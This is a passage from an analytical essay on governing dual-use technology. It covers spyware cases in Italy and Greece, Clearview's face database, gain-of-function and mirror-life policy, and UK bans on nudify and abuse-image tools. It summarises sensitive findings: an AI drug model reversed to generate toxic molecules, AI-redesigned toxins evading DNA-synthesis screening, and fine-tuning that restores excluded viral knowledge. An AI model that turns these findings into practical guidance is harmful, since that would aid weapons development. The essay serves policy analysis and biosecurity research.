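The Italian criminal investigation has since confirmed part of what Citizen Lab found. Police and university experts examined seven people's phones for prosecutors in Rome and Naples (Cronache della Campania, *Paragon case*, 2026). In March 2026 the prosecutors confirmed that someone had hacked Cancellato, Casarini and Caccia at the same time in late 2024, which suggested a single campaign (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Italian activists and journalist targeted by spyware in 2024, prosecutors confirm*,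 2026).

The shared timing is awkward for the Italian government, because its services admit to spying on two of the three. It doesn't prove a shared operator, though, and the government still denies hacking Cancellato. In Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026), the researcher John Scott-Railton asked why earlier official inquiries had missed the hack. By June, Italian magistrates had been investigating for more than a year, and Paragon had not answered the requests for help they had sent to Israel (Violante, 2026, *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana*).

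On 25 November 2026 the sea-rescue organisation Sea-Watch said that the phone of its Italian spokesperson, Giorgia Linardi, had also been infected (Il Post, *L'ong Sea-Watch dice che la sua portavoce in Italia è stata spiata*, 2026). Biselli's *Der Angriff auf uns ist Teil eines Angriffs auf die Demokratie* (2026) reports that the program was apparently different from those used in the earlier known cases, and that Sea-Watch is filing a criminal complaint. Nobody has publicly established who was responsible.

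### Checking the customer or checking the target

Blueprint for Free Speech's *Italian hacking scandal exposes the myth of 'ethical spyware'* argues that the affair discredits the idea of ethical spyware. It certainly discredits the idea that democracies are safe customers, as do the cases in Poland and Greece. In February 2026 a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, which sold the Predator spyware used on the journalist Thanasis Koukakis. The convictions were the first of their kind in Europe, but the court suspended the sentences pending appeal, and investigators have not identified who ordered the surveillance.

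Still, the two main Italian complaints differ. No one has admitted hacking Cancellato, so if an Italian agency did it, that was hidden misuse. The services did admit to spying on Casarini and Caccia, but the committee found that they had followed the law. A seller that relies on its customer's law to define proper use has no grounds to object to the second case, even if it thinks the law is too permissive.

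Vetting worked for the imaginary tool A because attackers and defenders were different people, so the developer could admit one group and refuse the other. A police force may use spyware on both murderers and journalists, and vetting the force cannot allow one use without the other. Suppose 60 agencies each spy on 100 people a year, five of whom are government critics. Refusing one agency spares five critics and loses 95 proper investigations. Checking each target before infection could in principle spare all 300 critics and keep all 5,700 proper investigations.

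Agencies differ, so refusing to sell to the worst of them is still worthwhile. But governments change after the sale, and a country score calculated when the contract is signed doesn't account for who will govern later. Citizen Lab points to Mexico, where researchers have linked abuse of Pegasus to two successive governments.

The objection to targeted spyware is mostly about misuse, and selling only to vetted governments doesn't prevent it because the abusers are among the approved buyers. Stricter controls could still help if they applied to each target.

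### Tools that cover everyone

Some surveillance tools, such as Clearview AI's database, work only by collecting information about people who are not suspected of anything. Clearview gathered more than 30 billion photographs from the internet and converted the faces into numerical codes, so that a customer can upload a picture of a stranger and get back matching photographs with links to where they appeared. Even a search for one suspect depends on Clearview having already processed the faces of everyone else in the database.

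Clearview's early users included private companies, but it later restricted access to government clients, and in 2022 it settled a lawsuit in Illinois by agreeing not to sell its database to most private businesses in the United States. These restrictions did not prevent the Dutch fine, because the violation was collecting the data, which Clearview had done before any officer logged in. Clearview replied that it had no customers or place of business in the European Union and that the decision was unenforceable, so the ruling may do little to protect people in the Netherlands.

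Clearview's defenders can reply that people posted the pictures publicly, that software does the comparing, and that an officer sees only the few likely matches. Police have also used it to identify victims of child abuse they might not have found otherwise. These are arguments that the purpose is good enough to justify the collection, and they should be answered as such. One answer is that a person who posts a holiday photograph has not agreed to let any stranger with a licence learn their name from a picture taken in the street. If that is right, even the most conscientious officer would be relying on a wrong already done to millions of people.

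Microsoft faced a similar objection over a much more general product. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft began a review and on 25 September announced that it had disabled some storage and artificial-intelligence services used by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

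The customer was who it claimed to be, and it was acting for a state that had authorised the work. Microsoft withdrew the services because of what the customer was doing with them, and did not accuse it of letting outsiders in or passing on its access. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic similarly objected to the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance.

Cloud storage has no objectionable purpose of its own, so Microsoft could stop the unit's use of it and keep selling the product, including other services to the Israeli military. Because Microsoft runs the servers, it could also switch the services off. But it acted only after journalists told it what was happening. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's data, a restriction that also protects ordinary customers. It also could not stop the unit from moving the recordings elsewhere,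 and the Guardian reported that the unit did so within days of the first article.

Spyware under a warrant and a store of everyone's calls therefore need different treatment, even if the same agency runs both.

| | Spyware used on a suspect under a warrant | Face database or call archive covering everyone |
|---|---|---|
| People affected by the approved use | The suspect and whoever writes to them | Everyone whose face or calls the system holds |
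| Reason for including a person | Evidence about that person | Having a photograph online or making a call |
| What critics fear | The agency will choose the wrong targets | The approved use itself |
| What a warrant for each search would add | A check on the choice of target | A check on who sees the data, after its collection |

The distinction can blur. A government that infects thousands of phones with little evidence is conducting mass surveillance, even if it infects them one at a time. Conversely, a face search limited to photographs of convicted offenders is much closer to targeted investigation than Clearview's service is. Some people also accept bulk collection if a court controls every search, and European human-rights judges have allowed it with strict safeguards. Those who accept bulk collection are rejecting the intended-use objection. They may be right, but they need to justify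 the collection itself, and a list of approved users is not enough to do that.

### How far better controls could go

The best case for selling spyware to vetted governments begins with an independent judge who approves each target based on evidence, for a fixed period. The system would then refuse to infect a phone without a valid approval, and would record every attempt. Engineers can make the record very hard to alter unnoticed by giving each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. Deleting or changing an old entry then breaks every later code, and if a court holds a copy of the latest code, the agency cannot recalculate them all without being detected.

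An auditor could use that record to answer the question that Italy and Paragon left open. The Italian services reasonably objected to a foreign company reading through their operations. But a security-cleared expert working for an Italian court could search the logs for Cancellato's number and report only whether it was there, without exposing the other targets.

In June 2023, after a committee of inquiry into Pegasus, the European Parliament recommended several related measures, including telling people afterwards that they had been surveilled, giving them effective remedies and giving independent bodies access to data. Rijtano found that, three years later, neither the European Commission nor the member states had acted on the recommendations. In Spain and Hungary, state secrecy still prevents victims from learning who spied on them. Overseers are also vulnerable to spyware. Popa (2026),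 in *EU urged to act after Pegasus hit its spyware inquiry*, reports that someone used Pegasus to hack a member of the committee during the inquiry.

Governments are also trying to agree on standards through the Pall Mall Process, which France and Britain launched in February 2024. It aims to curb irresponsible uses of commercial hacking tools while allowing for proper ones. In April 2025 it produced a voluntary code of practice for states. In its January 2026 report, NSO cited its participation in the process as evidence of responsible conduct, but French and British officials told The Record that they had not invited the company. A British official added that responding to the consultation did not make anyone a responsible actor. Scott-Railton wanted the organisers to disqualify NSO. Others prefer to keep the worst companies involved in the hope that they will reform, and worry that strict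 rules would drive them underground.

Even a well-designed system does not log the agency's use of a second spyware program bought elsewhere. Judges approve requests on evidence that the agency selects, and a judge in one country has little reason to protect a critic who has fled to another.

Supporters of a ban think these problems are too serious to leave unresolved while sales continue. In response to NSO's first report, Amnesty International called for a halt to sales and transfers until states adopt proper human-rights rules (*NSO Group's new transparency report is "another missed opportunity"*). In February 2022 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in EU institutions, went further and recommended banning the development and use in the EU of spyware as powerful as Pegasus.

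One argument for a ban applies even if the customer never misuses the spyware. Spyware depends on flaws that the maker of the phone or app doesn't know about, and the seller has to keep them secret for the product to work. The same flaws are in the phones of people no agency wants to watch. When Graphite infected the two journalists' iPhones, Apple's software had such a flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. A warrant protects the suspect from arbitrary surveillance, but it doesn't protect everyone else whose phone has the flaw. The seller did not create the flaw, and a criminal might never have found it, but by keeping it secret the seller leaves those people exposed for longer.

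The main reply is that a ban would also lead to deaths if spyware helps to find kidnappers and prevent attacks. A ban might also push governments to demand back doors in encryption, which would weaken security for everybody. NSO quotes an anonymous customer as saying that NSO's tools had helped prevent more than 100 acts of terrorism, but nobody outside can check how many of those attacks were real or whether ordinary police work would have stopped them. Secrecy hides both misuse and the evidence for the value and necessity premises.

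For targeted spyware, that seems to support a halt to sales that can be lifted, more than a permanent ban. The purpose is defensible, but the sellers have not shown that their controls work. The burden of proof should be on them because they hold the contracts and their customers hold the logs. Paragon proposed its log check to Italy only after WhatsApp had warned the targets. A seller could instead name an independent examiner in the contract who may inspect the logs at any time, and refuse to supply governments that will not sign.

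## Biology and research that makes the hazard it studies

Unlike spyware companies, which exploit existing flaws, some biologists create new hazards to learn how to protect people from them, for example by altering a virus so that it spreads more easily. A locked laboratory and vetted staff may keep the hazard away from outsiders, but they don't show that anyone needed to make it. Whether anyone did depends on the necessity premise, that nothing less dangerous would do the same good. Governments have argued over this premise for decades, and the United States has at times written it into its funding rules.

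### The general purpose criterion

Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which the US National Academies reprint, bans member states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents or toxins in kinds and amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this rule the *general purpose criterion*, and the treaty uses it instead of a list of forbidden germs. A laboratory may keep a small sample of a deadly bacterium to check that a vaccine works, but a government that keeps a warehouse full of it with no medical use is breaking the treaty. The rule also covers organisms that nobody has made yet, because it applies to agents whatever their origin.

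Security is not part of this test. A state that kept germ weapons would be in breach however well it guarded them, because Article I forbids it to have them at all. A careless vaccine laboratory is dangerous, but that does not make it a weapons programme.

Secure storage has not settled whether to keep the last known stocks of smallpox virus. The World Health Organization allows one centre in the United States and one in Russia to hold them, and both guard them closely. Governments have argued for decades over whether to destroy the stocks, mainly because they disagree about whether anyone needs the live virus to develop vaccines and drugs. PreventionWeb's *Biological Agents* notes concerns that other stocks may exist, which would strengthen the case for continuing the research.

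The criterion's main weakness is that outsiders can't easily tell what a laboratory's work is for. The international lawyer Richard Falk warned in 1984 that only intent separated offensive from defensive research, and that this invited abuse. The Convention has no inspectors to check. Negotiators spent years on a protocol to strengthen it, but in 2001 the United States rejected both the draft and the format of the talks, as Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002) recount in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*.

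### The American defence projects disclosed in 2001

Weeks later, on 4 September 2001, the New York Times revealed three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from equipment bought on the open market, to find out how easily a terrorist could do the same. Neither project used a real weapons agent. The Defense Intelligence Agency also planned to make a strain of anthrax like one that Russian scientists had engineered, and to test whether the vaccine American soldiers were receiving worked against it.

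Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke defended the work in a briefing that day, saying that the United States had complied with the Convention in every instance (International Information Programs, *Transcript*, 2001). The necessity argument was strongest for the anthrax strain. If a rival already has a strain that might defeat the vaccine, an army that never tests against it may be sending soldiers out with false confidence. American officials had asked Russia for a sample, which would have made it unnecessary to create the strain again, but they did not get one.

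Critics accept that some defensive work is plainly harmless. The article *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* puts detectors, filters and training for emergency crews in that group, but describes "threat assessment" projects as less credibly defensive. It also describes a wide legal grey area between permitted and forbidden work.

The model bomb was the hardest of the three to defend. Article I allows agents and toxins for peaceful purposes, but a separate clause bans weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes, and it doesn't repeat that allowance. The CIA could answer that it had designed the model for study, which made it more like the museum's replica thumbscrew than an instrument of torture. But any government could build the same bomb and give the same answer, and because the project was secret, no outsider could have checked the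 explanation. Brugger reported in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that other governments said little.

American history gives some support to the critics' claim that building the threat is unnecessary, since much protection was available without it. Between 1941 and 1969 the United States assessed biological threats as part of a weapons programme, which produced a stockpile but few medical defences. After the country gave up the weapons, the army ran an unclassified medical programme that improved vaccines and treatments with no secret offensive programme beside it. Defenders of the 2001 projects can reply that the medical programme could not show whether its vaccines would work against an unfamiliar weapon.

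### The bird flu experiments of 2011

Scientists face the same problem in the open with *gain-of-function* research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* describes this as the study of infectious agents that researchers have altered to spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts. The researchers hope to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines in advance.

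H5N1 bird flu has killed about half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin announced that they had made versions that spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. That December a US government advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. American officials tried to find a way to give the full papers to scientists and health agencies with a good reason to see them.

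This early attempt at access control for dangerous knowledge failed. Nobody had an agreed way to decide who qualified or to bind recipients in other countries. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full, partly because they did not expect a restricted system to work soon. In March, after the teams had revised their papers, the advisory board changed its position, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both came out within months. Flu researchers, who had meanwhile voluntarily halted such experiments, resumed them in January 2013, shortly before the US government issued new rules (Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*).

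### Better laboratories, or no experiment

People who object to these experiments often combine two arguments that call for different remedies. The safety argument is that the altered virus may escape, and the remedy is a better laboratory. The purpose argument is that the knowledge is not worth that risk, and the remedy is not to do the experiment.

Even at their closest, estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than three million. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby calculated in 2014 that one year of such work in one high-security laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. They put the average toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Fouchier replied that, with his laboratory's precautions, an accident would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

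If their figures were right and a new building with better training cut the risk a hundredfold, the expected toll would fall to between 20 and 14,000 deaths per laboratory-year. The research would still have to save that many people to be worth doing, and the building has no effect on how many it saves. Better laboratories also would not stop a reader from copying a published result, which was the advisory board's original fear.

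The main question is therefore whether the experiments save lives. Supporters say that knowing which genetic changes matter helps health agencies notice when a wild virus becomes more dangerous. Critics say that the same change can have different effects in another strain, and that a natural virus may adapt through different changes. Lipsitch also argued, with the epidemiologist Alison Galvani, that scientists could learn much of what matters by safer means, such as studying single viral proteins or comparing strains that already infect people.

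Several virologists disagreed in 2015, arguing that altering a virus and observing the result is the only way to know for certain what its genes do (The Verge (2017)). They are probably right about certainty. But health ministries routinely choose which vaccines to stockpile using uncertain evidence, and if a ministry would make the same choice without the experiment, then certainty was not worth the risk. The necessity premise thus depends on what decision the knowledge is supposed to improve, and it would be reasonable to require researchers who propose such work to name that decision.

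The objection to the purpose of this research differs from the objection to face databases. Virologists want to protect people, and most critics claim that their work imposes a large risk on the public for a small benefit, not that it would wrong anyone if it carried no risk. The safety of the work therefore affects whether its purpose justifies it. Radiation regulators similarly consider how far protection can be improved before they decide whether a use is justified.

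### American policy from the 2014 pause to late 2026

| Date | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | Policies on "dual use research of concern" | Extra review for listed agents and types of experiment |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | No new money for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS |
| December 2017 | Review framework | Funding possible again after a special review |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | One system in place of the earlier ones, with wider coverage |
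| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Suspension of suspect projects until a stricter policy exists |
| July 2026 | Policy on stopping high-risk research | No federal money for seven kinds of outcome |

The 2014 pause followed accidents at government laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax. The pause was a response to the safety argument, but the framework that ended it in 2017 also dealt with purpose. Reviewers could approve a project only if, among other conditions, no feasible and equally effective method would answer the same question at less risk. This made the strong form of the necessity premise a condition for public money. The framework had a limited effect because funders sent only a handful of projects for review in the first years. Lipsitch called the extra review a small step forward, but thought a proper review should disallow the experiments,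 since "a laboratory accident could spark a pandemic killing millions".

The 2024 policy came closer to satisfying both sides. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave it an A minus, though he complained that the public would learn too little about the projects under review. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins who has warned against impeding useful research, was also broadly positive. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an order to replace it.

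The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) blamed the previous administration for allowing dangerous work with too little oversight. Within days, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, stopped accepting applications for such work. In June it told grant holders that it was terminating or suspending projects (NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025)). The administration then missed the order's deadlines for a new policy. In September, Reason (2025) reported that critics of the research feared the administration would not follow through.

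*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), released on 20 July 2026, bars federal funding for research on biological agents that is intended to produce any of seven outcomes, produces one, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the consequences for society could be seriously harmful. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or easier to spread, weakening a vaccine's protection, and bringing back an extinct agent. The policy describes some research as so risky that it "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". Projects that might produce one of the outcomes go to an independent board. Applicants must submit a plan for reducing risk, but the policy states that this plan is not a way to get permission for banned work. They have to change the experiment so that the banned outcome does not occur.

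Under the 2017 framework, a scientist could answer an objection with strong safeguards and a good reason, but under the 2026 rule, safeguards cannot make a project acceptable once it meets the definition. The definition still leaves some room for judgment, because a footnote tells reviewers to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, and the policy says it does not prohibit developing countermeasures against bioterrorism. If the Defense Intelligence Agency proposed its 2001 anthrax strain today, the proposal would be to weaken a vaccine's protection, which is on the list, for a reason the policy otherwise protects.

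Scientists on both sides of the older dispute dislike this vagueness. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, said that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", and Gronvall thought it was meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology supports robust oversight but expects the bans to weaken the country's response to outbreaks (ASM 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. That is a good reply to the safety argument, but to answer the purpose argument he would need to show what the banned experiments have achieved.

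The best evidence that the rules are too broad is the list of projects that officials paused in 2025. About half of the 40 concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so an escape is very unlikely to start a pandemic. So many tuberculosis projects may be on the list because researchers often study the bacterium's resistance to useful drugs, which is one of the seven outcomes.

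The pause was still in force in mid-November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said it would last until the agency set its own requirements, due within 120 days of the policy, by 17 November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still advised institutions to watch for them. The ban applies only to federal money, although the government says it will explore ways to control privately funded work. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

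The White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences research exempts purely computational work, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country or institution on the government's list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor the use of AI in biology instead. The exemption makes sense if the main worry is a laboratory escape, since a design in a computer can't infect anyone, but it makes less sense if the worry is what other people could do with the knowledge.

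### A drug-discovery model run in reverse

An experiment shows how little it can take to design toxic chemicals. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to propose new medicines. For a Swiss government conference on threats from new technology, they asked what would happen if someone misused their software. They published the answer with Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022).

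The company's software normally penalises candidate molecules that it predicts will be toxic, but the researchers made it reward toxicity instead. In under six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules that scored above their threshold. They included known chemical warfare agents that had not been in the training data, and new molecules with a higher predicted toxicity than the known agents. The team made none of them. The scores were predictions, so some might be harmless, impossible to make or both. Someone would also need materials and skill to produce any of them.

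The optimisation test gives different results for the two settings. In ordinary use, the program is optimised to find medicines that do not poison people. This requires a good model of toxicity, so the company can't remove the dangerous knowledge without making its medicines less safe. After the reversal, the program was optimised to find poisons, although the researchers' aim was to warn their colleagues.

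The team suggested that developers could offer such models through an API, with code and data available on request, as OpenAI had done with its language model GPT-3, and said it would restrict its own future models this way. It also called for ethics training and a hotline for reporting misuse. With an API, only the company could have changed the score, so a customer could not have reversed it. But the researchers also pointed out that much of the software and toxicity data was public, and that nobody can delete the knowledge of how to do it. Someone with the right training could therefore build a similar program without applying to the company. Restricting access was still sensible, since it causes honest users little inconvenience, but the team presented it as one of several precautions.

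A written warning would have been safer than the experiment, but the result was far more persuasive. The chemists themselves had worked with these models for years without thinking much about misuse. They could also get the result without making any of the molecules or publishing the list.

### Toxin data released in tiers

A later study relied on the same restraint. Companies that make DNA to order check customers' requests against databases of dangerous sequences. In an October 2025 paper in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and colleagues tested whether AI could defeat that check. They used public protein-design tools to produce more than 70,000 versions of 72 proteins of concern, including toxins, with altered sequences that might have kept their function. Some of the four screening programs they tested missed many of these versions.

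The team told the screening companies before publishing and worked with them on repairs, after which the programs caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The necessity premise is easy to satisfy here because the companies could not repair a gap without examples of what was getting through. Sequences in a computer were the least dangerous examples to give them, since nobody had to make a toxin.

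Those examples would also show an attacker what the screening misses. *Science* therefore agreed to an arrangement in which the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code and sorts them into tiers by hazard. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. Biosecurity experts review each request, and successful applicants sign terms of use. The arrangement includes ongoing funding and rules for releasing material once it is no longer sensitive.

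This is the best case for managed access in the field, and it works for reasons that don't apply to most AI products. The people who need the data are few and easy to identify. A reviewer can check their purpose, repairing a screening program, against their job. That check is harder when AI developers vet biology researchers for general use of a model. Most other scientists can judge the paper from its published results. This arrangement also improves on 2012, when officials had to invent a system after the bird flu teams had written their papers.

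Approved users receive copies, as Cobalt Strike's customers did, so the non-profit cannot recall what it has released. The design tools are public, and a capable attacker could use them to generate similar sequences and test them. The tiers therefore mostly provide protection until every supplier has installed the repairs. Suppliers that do not screen at all are a bigger gap. According to Harvard Medical School, American rules will require researchers with NIH money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a new national screening policy, with a deadline of 13 July 2027, or 11 October 2027 for machines that make DNA in the laboratory. These deadlines apply to buyers with federal grants, which criminals are unlikely to have.

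### Leaving hazardous data out of the model

Developers of biological models can also try to avoid creating the hazard. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, was trained on the genomes of organisms across the tree of life. Anyone can download it, so its makers could not vet its users. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model then performed at about chance on proteins from such viruses. This denied help to vaccine researchers who study these viruses as well as to attackers.

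Later tests showed that the omission is only a partial barrier. In October 2025 Boyi Wei and colleagues reported that further training could quickly restore some of the missing ability, and that the model had contained some relevant information all along. In November James Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 on sequences from 110 human viruses. It became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and gained some ability to recognise mutations that help a virus escape immunity. It scored 0.6 on that second task, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. These results show that someone can partly undo the exclusion, but not that the resulting model would be much use to them.

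Results from language models are more encouraging. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, describes models with about 7 billion parameters whose training data excluded texts on biological threats. These models did as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing material, over ten times more than models made safe only after training. But they could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. The tests on genomes and on text measured different abilities, so they don't show which kind of model is safer. They do suggest that excluding data delays dangerous abilities by an amount that varies a great deal.

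Two proposals from 2026 would limit the knowledge to people who need it. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* that February, would leave most biological data open and restrict a narrow band of new data that links a pathogen's genes to dangerous traits, such as how easily it spreads. The modular approach described earlier, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, would let a developer provide dual-use knowledge to some users and withhold it from others. Both still require someone to decide who gets access. They are worth the trouble when the knowledge has a use that nothing safer can serve. Otherwise, leaving it out is simpler and avoids the risk of theft.

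### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules are *chiral*, meaning they come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be a cell built entirely from the opposite forms. Such a cell was still strictly hypothetical in July 2026, according to Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*.

The scientists who warned against mirror life included people working in the field. Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, concluded that mirror bacteria could evade many of the immune defences of humans, animals and plants, because these depend on recognising molecules of the usual form. Natural predators might not stop the bacteria either. They wrote, in a passage quoted by Common Dreams, that mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures,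 should not be created" unless compelling new evidence shows that they are not extraordinarily dangerous. They also asked funders not to support attempts to make such organisms.

Engineered containment usually means changing an organism so that it cannot survive outside the laboratory. That may not be enough. Gated release of the imaginary tool A broke even at a leak risk of 9.8%, but if a leak did a million times more harm for the same benefit, the risk would have to stay below about 1 in 10 million. Showing by testing, with 95% confidence, that a safeguard fails less often than that would take about 30 million trials without a failure. A safeguard designed against accidents also does not stop someone else from building the organism without it. Think Global Health argues that once the technology exists, it is hard to see how anyone could stop a determined bad actor.

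Strictly, this is still a leak objection, since nobody claims that a mirror cell in a perfectly sealed box would wrong anyone. In practice it is as strong as an existence objection, because no verifiable safeguard would be good enough.

The necessity premise is also weak here. Mirror molecules resist breakdown in the body, which makes them promising medicines, but chemists can make many of them without living mirror cells. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board, in a brief described by United Nations University, rates the risk from mirror molecules as low and the risk from self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. Mirror bacteria might produce such medicines more cheaply, and they would be fascinating to study. Scientists who joined the warning acknowledged the bacteria's appeal in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, and said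 they would normally defend research with as few limits as possible.

Since then many researchers, funders and policymakers have signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The firmest official step is the July 2026 American policy, which bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Huxiu reported in September that no government had yet passed a law against creating them, and that some scientists think a ban is premature. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to make mirror bacteria as weapons, but a laboratory that wanted them for medicine could claim a peaceful purpose. NTI's *Risky Business* recommends that funders restrict money for high-risk work and that suppliers screen customers for critical materials, and the Carnegie Endowment has convened a working group to draft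 recommendations for governments.

The remaining dispute is over how early to stop. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a panel at which Gérard Escher argued for a few clear and narrow red lines over a sweeping global framework. One candidate is the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that cells use to build proteins. It could make mirror medicines that chemists find hard to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. At a National Academies workshop, one speaker suggested treating its creation as a red line, while others thought that natural barriers might limit progress or that it was too early to choose measures. A mirror ribosome cannot reproduce by itself, so the case against making one depends on how confident people are that nobody will take the remaining steps to a mirror cell.

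## Laws that ban making a tool, and whether safeguards are a defence

The American policy on mirror organisms withholds federal money but does not make creating one a crime. Britain has gone further with two kinds of image-making software, making it a crime to create them. Someone charged with making a tool for faking nude pictures of adults can cite the steps they took against abuse as a defence, but that defence is not available to someone who makes a tool for producing images of child sexual abuse.

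### Fake intimate images of adults

Until recently, British regulators could do little about undressing apps beyond restricting who used them. Viscount Colville of Culross told the House of Lords on 9 December 2025 that Ofcom had that week fined an app called Nudify for failing to carry out compulsory age checks (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Proper checks would have kept children from using the app, but adults could still have used it to make fake nude images of other people. Colville was supporting Baroness Bertin's amendment to ban such apps altogether, and the government responded with its own ban.

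That ban is in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which adds section 66I to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Since 29 June 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". These are fakes that appear to show a person naked, covered only by underwear or engaged in a sexual act. The "thing" can be a program, a file or an online service. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine, and a company director who agrees to the offence or deliberately ignores it is also guilty.

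The Act's own test of purpose is whether a reasonable person, "having regard to all the circumstances", would think the tool was made or supplied for this use. A maker therefore cannot avoid the ban by calling the product an art program. A court can consider how the maker trained and advertised it and what customers do with it, which is most of the evidence used in the four tests of purpose. An app that only undresses people is an easy case, but a general image editor such as Grok is harder because the evidence about its purpose is mixed.

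The definition of a generator does not mention consent. Two ministers, Hanson and Levitt (2026), wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the offence would capture every such generator, whether or not the people in the images had agreed. Consent matters only to the defence, under which the accused must prove that they "took all reasonable steps" to prevent the tool from being used to create intimate images of people without their consent. The Act therefore requires a developer who relies on access controls to prove the containment premise, and it defines containment by what happens to the person depicted.

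Parliament did not list the steps that count as reasonable, but some designs clearly come closer than others. A box that customers tick to say they have consent is almost no evidence of it. An identity check establishes who the customer is, but as the January paywall showed, an identified customer can still use the tool to undress a stranger in a photograph. A service could require the person in the photograph to take a live selfie, match the two faces, and record that person's agreement to the particular image. This would be a serious attempt to check consent, although it could not detect whether a partner had threatened the person into agreeing.

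If a service edits only photographs that match the verified customer's own face, a know-your-customer check is mostly enough to establish consent, because the customer is the person whose consent matters.

The defence may still be too demanding for some lawful makers. A small company that serves adult performers has to build a consent system that would persuade a court it took "all" reasonable steps, which is a high standard. Someone who publishes a downloadable model cannot check anybody's consent after the download. They could remove nude images from the training data or decide not to publish, but they cannot rely on a filter that users can delete. Ministers respond that the ban should fall on those who design, supply and profit from these tools. Separate offences cover customers who create such an image or ask someone else to create it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement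 No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought those offences into force on 6 February.

The offence could also prove too weak against foreign companies. It covers acts in England and Wales, and acts abroad by British nationals and British companies. A prosecutor charging a company with no British presence would have to persuade a court that offering the service to customers in England was enough for the offence to apply, and would then have to bring a defendant to court.

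### Images of child sexual abuse

Section 72 of the same Act adds section 46A, which makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine. Unlike section 66I, it covers people who only possess the tool, and controlling who uses it, however carefully, is not a defence.

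According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offence is aimed at offenders who take an off-the-shelf image model and train it further on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child. Some sell the resulting models to other offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, found an anonymous web page linking to models featuring the likenesses of 128 named victims. In 2025 it identified 3,443 abuse videos made with AI, up from 13 the year before.

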